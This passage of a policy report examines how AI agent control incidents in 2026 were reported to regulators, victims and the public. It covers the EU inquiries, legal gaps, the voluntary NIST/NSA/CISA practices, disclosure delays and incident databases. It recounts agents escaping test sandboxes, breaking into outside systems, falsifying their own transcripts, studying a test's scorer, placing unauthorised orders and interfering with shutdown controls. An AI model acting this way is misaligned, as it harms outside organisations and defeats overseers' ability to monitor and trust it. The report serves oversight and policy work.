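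The Commission asked about the incidents in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, so these questions may have followed the more general ones in August. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November.

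On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has found no violation so far, although some news reports already call its questions an investigation. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let it act against the companies without proving that either reported too late or too little.

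If the replies do not satisfy the AI Office, it can run its own evaluation of the model. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

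The inquiry fills only some of the gaps in the reporting duty. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Victims also have little say. The Commission's complaints tool does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build products on a provider's model can complain about the provider through a separate channel, and the provider's own staff can report anonymously. A company whose only connection to the model is that an agent broke into its systems can use neither channel.

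### The gap in US federal law

Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out. The September White House accord and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA are both voluntary. SB 53 allows Cal OES to recognise federal reporting standards that are at least as strict as California's, and developers could then follow those instead.

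Existing cyber law mostly requires the victim to report. California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, as KQED notes. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to write rules requiring organisations in critical sectors to report serious attacks to it within 72 hours.

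Suppose a company's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's ordering system and copies its customer list. The supplier may have to notify its customers, its investors and perhaps the government. The company whose agent did it has no similar duty, even if its logs contain the only full record of what happened. If the supplier doesn't notice the intrusion, as happened with two companies in the Irregular cases, it can't report it.

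A developer can also be a victim of its own agents. When OpenAI's agents compromised its internal systems, the company found no effect on customer data, so a law about leaked personal data would probably not have required it to report the incident.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes unauthorised access a crime but creates no duty to report it. Prosecutors must prove that someone accessed the computer intentionally, and Fischer and Presta argue that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. OpenAI has said that it communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a criminal violation and lead to an indictment or sanctions.

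### The late notice to Australia

The Medicare case shows what can happen when a developer doesn't have to notify the victim. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited about a month after discovering that its agent had entered the portal before it told the Australian government, by emailing a general public inbox. The notice came 84 days after the intrusion, so roughly 53 days passed before the discovery and 31 after it.

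A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by about four weeks, and California's 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by about 16 days. But neither deadline would have helped Australia directly, even if the incident had met the definition, because the report would have gone to an American state agency. The EU's rules also send reports to authorities rather than to victims.

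Australia's laws have the same limitation as the American ones. Its Privacy Act requires an organisation to give notice when it suffers a data breach likely to cause serious harm, and its critical infrastructure law requires the organisation responsible for an asset to report cyberattacks on it. Neither law is aimed at a foreign developer whose agent breaks into these organisations' systems.

OpenAI apologised to Australia for how it had handled the case. It admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. The EU's rules address this problem by letting companies send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

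## How does voluntary disclosure work, and what does it leave out?

The reporting laws miss most of the known incidents, so the public has learned about them mainly from accounts that developers and testers chose to publish. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which describes what they would like developers and testers to record and share. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but it may also suit companies that use such agents.

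The practices have no enforcement mechanism. The agencies call them voluntary and expressly do not offer them as legal or compliance guidance, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### The ten federal practices

| Stage | Practice | Examples of what the agencies ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access their task needs; state the task's limits in their instructions; expect them to find and exploit weak points |
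| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Set criteria for severity; run drills; start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; red-team the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model, its environment and its logs; check whether similar agents took part |
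| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials the agents reached |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from trusted copies; test the controls before restarting; record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties first, then share more voluntarily |
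| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Some of these practices would have applied directly to the summer's failures. In July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests the day before the breakout. Under Practice 7, the operator should also confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown all work before any agent runs again.

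Practice 2 allows one risk assessment to cover several runs. This is a gap, because AISI ran into problems by relying on a judgement it had made about weaker models.

### What evidence to keep

Under Practice 5, organisations should preserve logs, the model's weights and checkpoints (copies saved during training), the test environment, and the actions that the controls rejected. An investigator can use the weights to put the same model in a similar situation and watch what it does. Testing successive checkpoints can also show when in training a behaviour appeared, which is one of the things METR wanted investigations to establish.

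The agencies ask for these records only as far as an investigation needs them, but an organisation has to keep them before it knows whether there will be an investigation. The National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile keeping these records with their deletion schedules and privacy duties in advance.

Evidence held by the affected organisation may disappear sooner. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar says audit logs are typically kept for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal, which would have left six days to save the records if they were kept for 90 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

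Those outside logs are valuable because the agent did not write them. If a purchasing agent falsified its transcript, as some agents did during the Hugging Face attack, the supplier's order log would still show what the agent had bought.

### Telling the people affected

Under practice 8, a developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only used those systems to reach another target. The developer should also give the affected parties' security teams timelines and transcripts. Hugging Face had to reconstruct thousands of the attackers' actions from its own side, and transcripts could have explained many of them.

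The Mitiga executive objects that the document is not written for affected outsiders. By the executive's count, about half of the incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices call for a developer to revoke the credentials it controls, which leaves the outsider to find and cancel the rest. They also omit access tokens and similar permissions from the list of things to monitor, although agents use these to act in other people's systems.

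This complaint is largely right, although a security firm has a commercial interest in making it. Practice 8 asks developers to warn outsiders, but outsiders get little advice on what to do once warned. The drafting process may have contributed to this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a NIST consortium's Task Group 8 commented on the document, and MeriTalk describes that group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents.

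The executive suggests that companies write notification terms into their contracts with agent vendors. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms. Such terms would help a vendor's customers, but not an organisation that an agent reaches by chance, as Claude reached the Philadelphia police through a randomly selected web page.

### Telling the government and the public

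Practice 9 begins with existing legal duties, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. The agencies then invite organisations to send information about control incidents and near misses to specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, not only on which systems it compromised. Events like OpenAI's failed escape of 8 May might reach the government this way, because the reporting laws mostly don't cover near misses.

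The Vanguard USA puts public disclosure last and calls for it only "where appropriate". An organisation decides for itself what is appropriate, so it could follow all ten practices and publish nothing.

The NSA (2026) made the scope of the guidance less clear when it announced it. It strongly encouraged "all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt the practices, a far larger group than the main audience. It also described control incidents as actions with real-world impacts, but the agencies' definition includes incidents that affect no one outside the organisation. A company that read only the press release might not report an agent that left its sandbox and then did nothing.

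The practices may gain some force indirectly. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and used its agents reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If a company's agent placed an unauthorised order and the company had kept no transcript, it might then have to explain the missing transcript in court.

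The prospect of lawsuits or prosecution gives companies a reason to write less down. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. The National Law Review article advises companies to consider putting lawyers in charge of investigations so that legal privilege can keep some of the findings out of court, which could also keep them from the public.

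### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The White House has used much firmer language than the agencies. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the administration's AI policy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Within a week, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

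The statement probably binds nobody, although TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report, calls it the first binding message to the industry. The Force's task is to coordinate and recommend, and no known statute lets it impose a reporting duty. A week after the statement, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. It would not need to consider this if developers already had a legal duty to report.

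In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, said that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as a backstop. Those laws may make a company pay for harm, but that is different from making it report an incident. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department has also set up a task force to coordinate its AI cases and work with Clayton's group. The department can prosecute crimes under existing law, but it can't create a duty to disclose incidents.

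Still, a developer would be unwise to ignore the demand, because officials held back the general release of GPT-5.6 without needing a new law. "Immediately" also needs a defined starting point, because months can pass between an incident and its discovery.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Hoefer notes that the process covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as well as agents that exceed their limits. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards to the Force, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

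The process was apparently still unfinished in December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that, after talks with officials early that month, AI companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and wanted an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. These plans put the September White House accord into practice but don't specify where developers should send incident reports. The Force's recommendations are due in the first half of February.

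### How long disclosure takes

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October, the ledger contained 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The root cause was fully public in about 14 cases (24%), and the exact model and version in about seven (12%).

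Manifold also looked for other details of each agent's setup, such as its standing instructions and reasoning settings. Of all these details, 92% were missing or incomplete.

Manifold benefits if companies worry about rogue agents, so its method deserves scrutiny. The ledger includes only disclosed incidents, so the median delay leaves out cases that a company never finds or never publishes. The closing date also favours short delays, because an incident that began in September could be included only if it was disclosed within 59 days, which is less than the 70-day median. For both reasons, 70 days is probably too low for incidents in general.

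Other features make the figures less certain, but it is unclear whether they raise or lower them. One publication can report several incidents, so many of the delays may come from one company's search of its archives. The percentages also depend on what Manifold counts as "fully" disclosed, and IT Brew does not give the scoring rule.

The median also combines the time a company takes to notice an incident with the time it then takes to publish, so it does not show which step is slow.

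### Three reports compared

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the most detailed accounts of incidents. The table compares what each disclosed about its main incidents, including later updates. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* dates AISI's report to 4 August.

| Item | AISI: July test runs | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: four cases at Irregular |
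|---|---|---|---|
| Days from first action to first publication | 10 | 13 | 91–120 for the first three; 221–251 for the fourth |
| Models | Both models that misbehaved | GPT-5.6 Sol by name; the research model only by description | Three by name; one internal model by description |
| Number of runs | 122, of which 10 went wrong | Outside investigators gave the number of agents | 141,006 in the first search; about 481 million transcripts in the second |
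| Agents' actions | A list of 19 | A dated sequence, including earlier warnings | A description of each case; the first left out deleted records |
| Affected parties | GitHub | Hugging Face; outsiders later found more than 10 websites that OpenAI had not mentioned | Companies not named |
| Explanation | Open internet access, a faulty prompt in some runs and no rule against deception; AISI calls this incomplete | First, that agents wanted the test's solutions; outsiders found that they were studying the scorer | First, an operational failure; later, biased reading of evidence and recklessness |
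| The organisation's own mistakes | An outdated risk judgement; no live monitoring of the test | Missed warnings from May onwards | An internet connection left open by misunderstanding; a case missed in the first search |
| Outside investigation | METR review planned by Anthropic | METR and Redwood, published with redactions | METR review agreed in September |

AISI's report is the easiest to use for comparison because it gives both the number of runs and the number of failures. OpenAI's report is the most informative about people, and operators can learn from it how staff came to dismiss a real alarm. Neither report establishes whether training produced the agents' behaviour.

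Anthropic's two accounts are a good reason to treat a first report as provisional. Anthropic deserves credit for the corrections, but they came from further work that nobody had required.

According to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026), in September OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour an AI's developers did not intend, and disclosed six more incidents. The framework may make OpenAI's reports more consistent with one another, but readers can't compare them with Anthropic's unless both companies report the same items.

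### Flaws that outside researchers find

For many agents, no developer has the records to write such a report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. Some agents run on open models, which anyone can download and use on their own computer, so the model's developer never sees a transcript. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than OpenAI's escape. That ranking is debatable, since the worm was a demonstration and the escape was real. However, the public learned about the worm without relying on a developer to disclose it.

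Researchers can also find a flaw before it causes an incident. For example, one might discover that a purchasing agent treats a supplier's automatic reply as permission to buy. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish their findings. The flaw might get an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that CVE disclosures were a good reference point for agents, though not a perfect match.

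Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that general-purpose AI lacked a comparable route for reporting flaws. They proposed a standard report form and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for flaws. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and legally protect researchers who acted in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it might concern, because a flaw in one developer's model is often present in another's.

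A standard form is especially useful for agents because they don't behave the same way every time. If the purchasing agent buys without permission in one attempt out of 20, a developer who tries ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the failure and may dismiss the report. The researcher should therefore give the number of attempts and failures, and the agent's exact version and tools.

Developers have adopted parts of the proposal, mostly by offering rewards for successful attacks. In 2025 OpenAI raised its top reward for security bugs to $100,000, and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. That October, Google opened a reward programme for its AI products that paid the most for attacks that make a product take harmful actions in a user's account.

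An agent that buys chairs without an attacker involved does not fit these programmes well, although the federal definition of a control incident covers this behaviour. The researcher could use the reporting channel that practice 2 recommends, or the one that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must offer. But neither channel ensures that other developers hear about the flaw, so she would have to contact each of them herself.

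## What can regulators, researchers and the public learn from collected reports?

A report on one incident can explain why an agent failed, while a collection can help people find failures that keep recurring or that nobody has tested for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks single-incident causal analysis and cross-incident analysis. Today's collections are useful for finding kinds of failure, but they can't show how often agents fail.

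### One case and many cases

Single-case analysis starts with an event and works back to its causes. One method is the framework by Ezell and colleagues. Another is fault-tree analysis, which starts with the failure and branches down through the conditions that could have produced it. For example, an unwanted order for chairs goes through only if the agent tries to buy them and the payment system accepts the order. Preventing either would stop the purchase.

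If 40 of 50 reported unwanted orders went through payment systems without a spending limit, an analyst would still need to know how common such systems are among all purchasing agents. If 80% of agents work without a limit, 40 of 50 is what we would expect even if limits made no difference. Incident reports leave out agents that did nothing wrong, so the analyst needs data on those agents from another source.

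Cross-case analysis needs less detail about each case, but it needs the same kinds of information about all of them. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing frameworks differ in how they define and classify incidents and in what information they request.

Comparing incidents can reveal a shared cause. Each of Irregular's clients could look for causes in its own tests, but Irregular could compare the incidents its clients had disclosed, and it traced them to a single problem in one test scenario.

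### What each audience needs

To decide which failures call for a rule and which companies to inspect, regulators need comparable reports from every developer, including those that would rather not publish them. McGregor (2026) points out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that governments also use AI extensively, so they have their own interest in collecting reports of failures. McGregor heads the organisation behind the public AI Incident Database.

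Researchers need enough detail about the conditions of each failure to reproduce it. Other developers can act on less detail if they get it quickly. If one company's agent treats a supplier's automatic reply as permission to buy, competitors need to know the model, tools and settings so they can test their own agents that week.

Affected organisations need to know whether an agent reached their systems and what it did there. A report of "unauthorised access to a website" is too vague for a security team to act on, but visit times and account names would let the team search its logs. Much of this information should go to the victim and stay out of a public database.

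The public wants to know whether agents are becoming safer, but the number of reported incidents can be a very misleading measure of this.

### The missing denominator

Suppose companies ask their purchasing agents for a price one million times in the first year and four million times in the second, and reports of unwanted orders rise from 100 to 200. Reports per million requests fall from 100 to 50. If companies report the same share of failures in both years, the agents' failure rate has halved even though the number of incidents has doubled.

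Each request has become half as risky, but finance departments have twice as many orders to cancel. McGregor makes the same distinction for self-driving cars, whose total harm depends on how safe they are per mile and how many miles they travel.

Incident rates for agents have no denominator as obvious as miles travelled, since a single run may last a minute or 15 hours. For unwanted orders, the number of price requests is a better denominator than the number of tasks, because an agent summarising a document has little opportunity to buy anything. Developers have the records to count such opportunities but rarely publish the totals, although AISI's account of its July tests does include them.

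The share of failures that people notice and report can also change. The table shows three possible explanations for the same counts of 100 and 200 reports.

| Share of failures reported | True number of failures | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | 1,000, then 2,000 | Halves, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| 10%, then 5% | 1,000, then 4,000 | Stays at 1 in 1,000 |
| 10%, then 20% | 1,000 in both years | Falls by three quarters, to 1 in 4,000 |

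Nobody could tell from the reports alone which row is right. Detection also varies between companies and depends on people as well as software. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Many known events never reach a public collection. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes involving agents. Many had not been disclosed, and some were ordinary internal red-team tests. Public collections contain only a few hundred agent incidents, though an "episode" may be much smaller than an incident.

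### Duplicates, press attention and entries that are not failures

The AI Incident Database had 6,173 reports in May 2026 and 1,505 incidents in June. Several reports can describe the same incident, so a count of reports partly measures press attention. Totals for different collections may also use different units. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* lists over 14,000 entries for the OECD's monitor and over 5,000 for the AI Incident Database, but the second figure apparently counts reports rather than incidents.

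*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. It counts a coordinated campaign as one record, however many victims it had. This prevents one campaign from dominating the total, but it also gives a single lost file the same weight as an attack on thousands of people.

Repeated failures raise a similar problem. For example, Anthropic counted Claude Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeats among the field's unsolved questions.

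Some entries in incident databases do not describe failures. The Orca AI Incident Archive, an open database launched in September 2026, contained 354 entries on agent security. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), 70 of these were policy items, 85 were research, and only 127 involved confirmed harm. The archive tagged 25 entries as cases of agents running out of control. It had 121 entries for all of 2025 and 232 for the first nine months of 2026, but that increase could reflect more policy and research entries as well as more accidents.

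Recent months are also hard to judge because disclosures arrive late. Epidemiologists face the same problem, and use a technique called nowcasting to estimate current infections from incomplete reports. Researchers have tried nowcasting on AI incidents, and McGregor concluded that it was possible but "super hard".

### Patterns that do not need a failure rate

The Agent Incident Registry shows how easily a collection of reports can suggest a false pattern. Someone suffered real harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI acted. The share was 8% for assistants that respond to a user and 54% for fully autonomous agents, which could mislead a reader into concluding that autonomy makes agents nearly seven times as dangerous.

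But 76 of the 83 records about assistants came from researchers who had reported or demonstrated a flaw, usually without harming anyone, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. In a separate calculation on the whole registry, Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of attacks, accidents, disclosures and demonstrations, and the shares were 42% and 45%. Some of the figures behind that calculation rest on only a few cases, so it doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either.

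A single prolific publisher can also have a large effect on the figures. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share of records involving real harm from 24% to 31%.

The registry is more reliable for checking what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, each of which places an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads. But the registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. A company that used only InjecAgent would not find out whether its purchasing agent makes purchases nobody requested. Even without a denominator, a few real cases are enough to show that a test has a gap.

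Collected reports give much weaker support for conclusions about what agents never do. None of the 44 incidents METR had collected by June involved an agent that effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence, and METR inferred that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an incident in which the agent successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the collection. A month later, agents falsified some of their records during the attack on Hugging Face.

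### The main collections compared

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and people review the submissions. An incident can qualify if it caused harm or nearly did. But only 2% of the database's incidents occurred before a system was deployed, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies them with a language model. Most of the known control incidents of 2026 happened during training or tests, so the database is a poor place to look for them.

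The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from the news, and AI writes the summaries. Some are useful records of agent failures. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental management platform. The monitor also includes very different entries. *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) covers a 15-day experiment in a virtual world, and *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a general trend.

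The OECD also has a common reporting framework, a form with 29 criteria for describing incidents. It has no entries of its own. The criteria include how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor.

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database focuses on autonomous agents. The South African news site ITWeb reports that the database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. ITWeb does not explain how the database finds or checks its cases. It also reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms, which is more than the database's total.

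| Collection | Size | Source of entries | What it records | Use for agent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 incidents (June 2026) | Public submissions, reviewed by people | Harm or near harm; several optional classification schemes | Good for public failures of released products; poor for tests and training |
| OECD monitor | Over 14,000 entries (June 2026) | News reports | Harm, severity, those affected and place | Broad coverage, but little on how an agent failed |
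| OECD reporting framework | A form, with no entries | Whoever completes it | 29 criteria, including autonomy and interacting systems | Suitable questions, but useful only if organisations adopt it |
| Vienna database | 30 incidents since 2022 | Not stated by ITWeb | Type of incident; other fields not stated by ITWeb | Close to the subject, but too small for statistics |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records (September 2026) | Public sources, including security advisories, research and the press | How the agent failed, who triggered it, its autonomy and whether anyone suffered harm | The most detailed of these on how agents fail |

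Counts of agent incidents vary widely depending on who compiles them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public repository, which has 2,249 records. It found 979 candidates, removed 29 duplicates and excluded 255 others, which left 695 incidents. The Vienna database has less than a twentieth as many.

The Agent Incident Registry is the best of these for studying why agents fail, but it has weaknesses. One person made or settled the first labels, and a second reviewer could see them while checking. The team searched in English. Its employer sells security products for agents. Public sources also omitted much of what the team wanted to record. They did not show whether a safeguard had worked for 390 of the 487 records, and the team could not determine the agent's level of tool access for any of them.

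### Have shared reports changed anyone's practice?

The clearest example is Anthropic's search of its own records, which it began because of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Without that announcement, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its cases at Irregular.

AISI's incident also led to a better test, the simulation in which clearer instructions sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's failures. Other organisations can use that result even if they haven't had an incident.

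The organisations have also described changes to their controls. By 1 October AISI had announced more layers of network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test designs, according to Eurasia Review. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations, and OpenAI has said it fixed the flaws METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards. Irregular's clients can use its diagnosis to search their records for a particular test scenario.

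A developer's announcement that it has fixed a problem is weaker evidence than a test showing that the fix works. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published, and OpenAI's repairs in early July did not prevent the breakout that followed.

Some of these changes would be easy to test. An outsider could try to reach the internet from inside one of Anthropic's test environments. To check AISI's monitoring, someone could stage a harmless violation without warning the staff and measure how long they took to stop the run. The Eurasia Review article similarly suggests requiring the revised controls to withstand a challenge comparable to the original failure.

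A later fall in the number of incidents would not by itself show that Anthropic's agents behave better, because they now have fewer opportunities to reach outsiders during tests.

### What a usable record would hold

The Eurasia Review article proposes a short standard record for incidents and near misses. It would include the agent's assignment and tools, what the agent did or tried to do beyond the assignment, the supporting evidence, and any effects on outsiders. It would also include how the failure was detected and contained, and the conditions for restarting. Writers would have to separate what they observed from their theories about what the agent intended.

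For the chair order, such a record might include a manager's request for a price, the agent's access to a browser and a payment card, and its purchase of 200 chairs. The evidence would be the transcript and the supplier's order log. "The agent wanted to secure a discount" would go under theories.

That record would be enough for a single case, but comparisons across cases need several more items:

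- **Exposure:** how many similar requests the same version of the agent handled in the same period.
- **Separate dates:** when the incident began, when someone detected it and when it ended. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's form asks for these dates but doesn't define them, so "end" could mean the repair of the system or the end of the harm.
- **A permanent number:** one identifier for the incident, so that a developer's report, a victim's report and ten news articles don't become 12 incidents.
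- **Explicit gaps:** "unknown" where nobody has established a fact. An empty box for safeguards could otherwise look as if there were none.
- **Other agents:** every agent involved and what passed between them.

The last item matters because *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) found that draft EU guidance assumed an incident involves one system and one occurrence. A form built on that assumption would have no suitable field for recording the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

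Reporters cannot fill in everything on the first day. The Commission asks for only a likely cause at first and a full explanation later, whereas the OECD's framework has detailed categories of cause from the start. The Commission's approach suits agent incidents better, because early explanations are often wrong. Anthropic and outside investigators both revised the first explanations of the summer's incidents within weeks. A shared record should keep the earlier versions so readers can see what changed.

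Cybersecurity offers a working example of shared terms. In November, CISA revised its incident form to use the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA expects better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Reports of agent incidents would also need terms for actions that no attacker directed.

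### NIST's plans

NIST wants to develop common practices of this kind with industry, researchers and other parts of government. After holding a workshop with more than 400 participants in May, it announced plans for an Incident Management Community of Interest. According to MeriTalk, members could hold workshops and rehearse responses to imaginary incidents, and their experience would help NIST decide what guidance to write next.

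NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. The revision may include a part on misuse and malfunction, where a case like a purchasing agent ordering chairs by itself would fit. In May, NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides described this area of work as focused on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. Guidance with that focus could overlook small failures and near misses, which are often the least damaging incidents to learn from.

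Other work could help fill the gaps in today's collections. NIST may update its guides to keeping logs and sharing information about threats, according to ExecutiveGov. Participants in the NIST workshop also asked for common formats for incident reports. ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard in development, would address that request more directly by defining the data an AI incident report should contain. Slides from the workshop show that the standard draws on existing systems for reporting software flaws, faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products.

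None of the work ExecutiveGov describes would create a shared database, so somebody else would still have to collect the reports and merge the duplicates. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. If Congress passes the bill, the board could supply detailed analyses of individual cases. NIST has set no deadlines for its plans.

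## Should reporting be compulsory, and should it protect those who report?

Every collection of incidents depends on people deciding to report them. A law can require developers to report, but a company that expects its report to be used in court may write as little as the law allows. Legislators therefore have to decide which events developers must report and what developers risk by reporting them.

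Arnold and Llerena's basic argument for compulsory reporting is that AI companies know far more about their models and the risks than governments do, and may be reluctant to disclose serious events. They also argue that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Mackenzie Arnold has since said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", in remarks published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

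### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most complete proposal is GovAI's September 2026 policy brief. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned about the summer's incidents in other ways, so GovAI concludes that those laws have important gaps. The table matches the brief's recommendations with gaps that the events of 2026 exposed.

| Recommendation | Gap | Example from 2026 |
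|---|---|---|
| 1. Make near misses reportable | Most duties begin only after harm | An OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May |
| 2. Include training, evaluation and internal use | The EU exempts testing before release, within disputed limits; state laws require death, injury or another narrow condition | OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack |
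| 3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | No law requires one | OpenAI could have ended METR and Redwood's investigation at any time |
| 4. Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Victims may not know whom to contact | Hugging Face described the attack five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible |
| 5. Specify which data developers must keep | Records may disappear before anyone looks for them | Anthropic found its January case in August |
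| 6. Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A frank report can become evidence against its author | OpenAI described how its staff dismissed an alert in June |
| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check the fixes and share the lessons | Nobody has to verify a repair or warn other developers | METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published |

### Near misses

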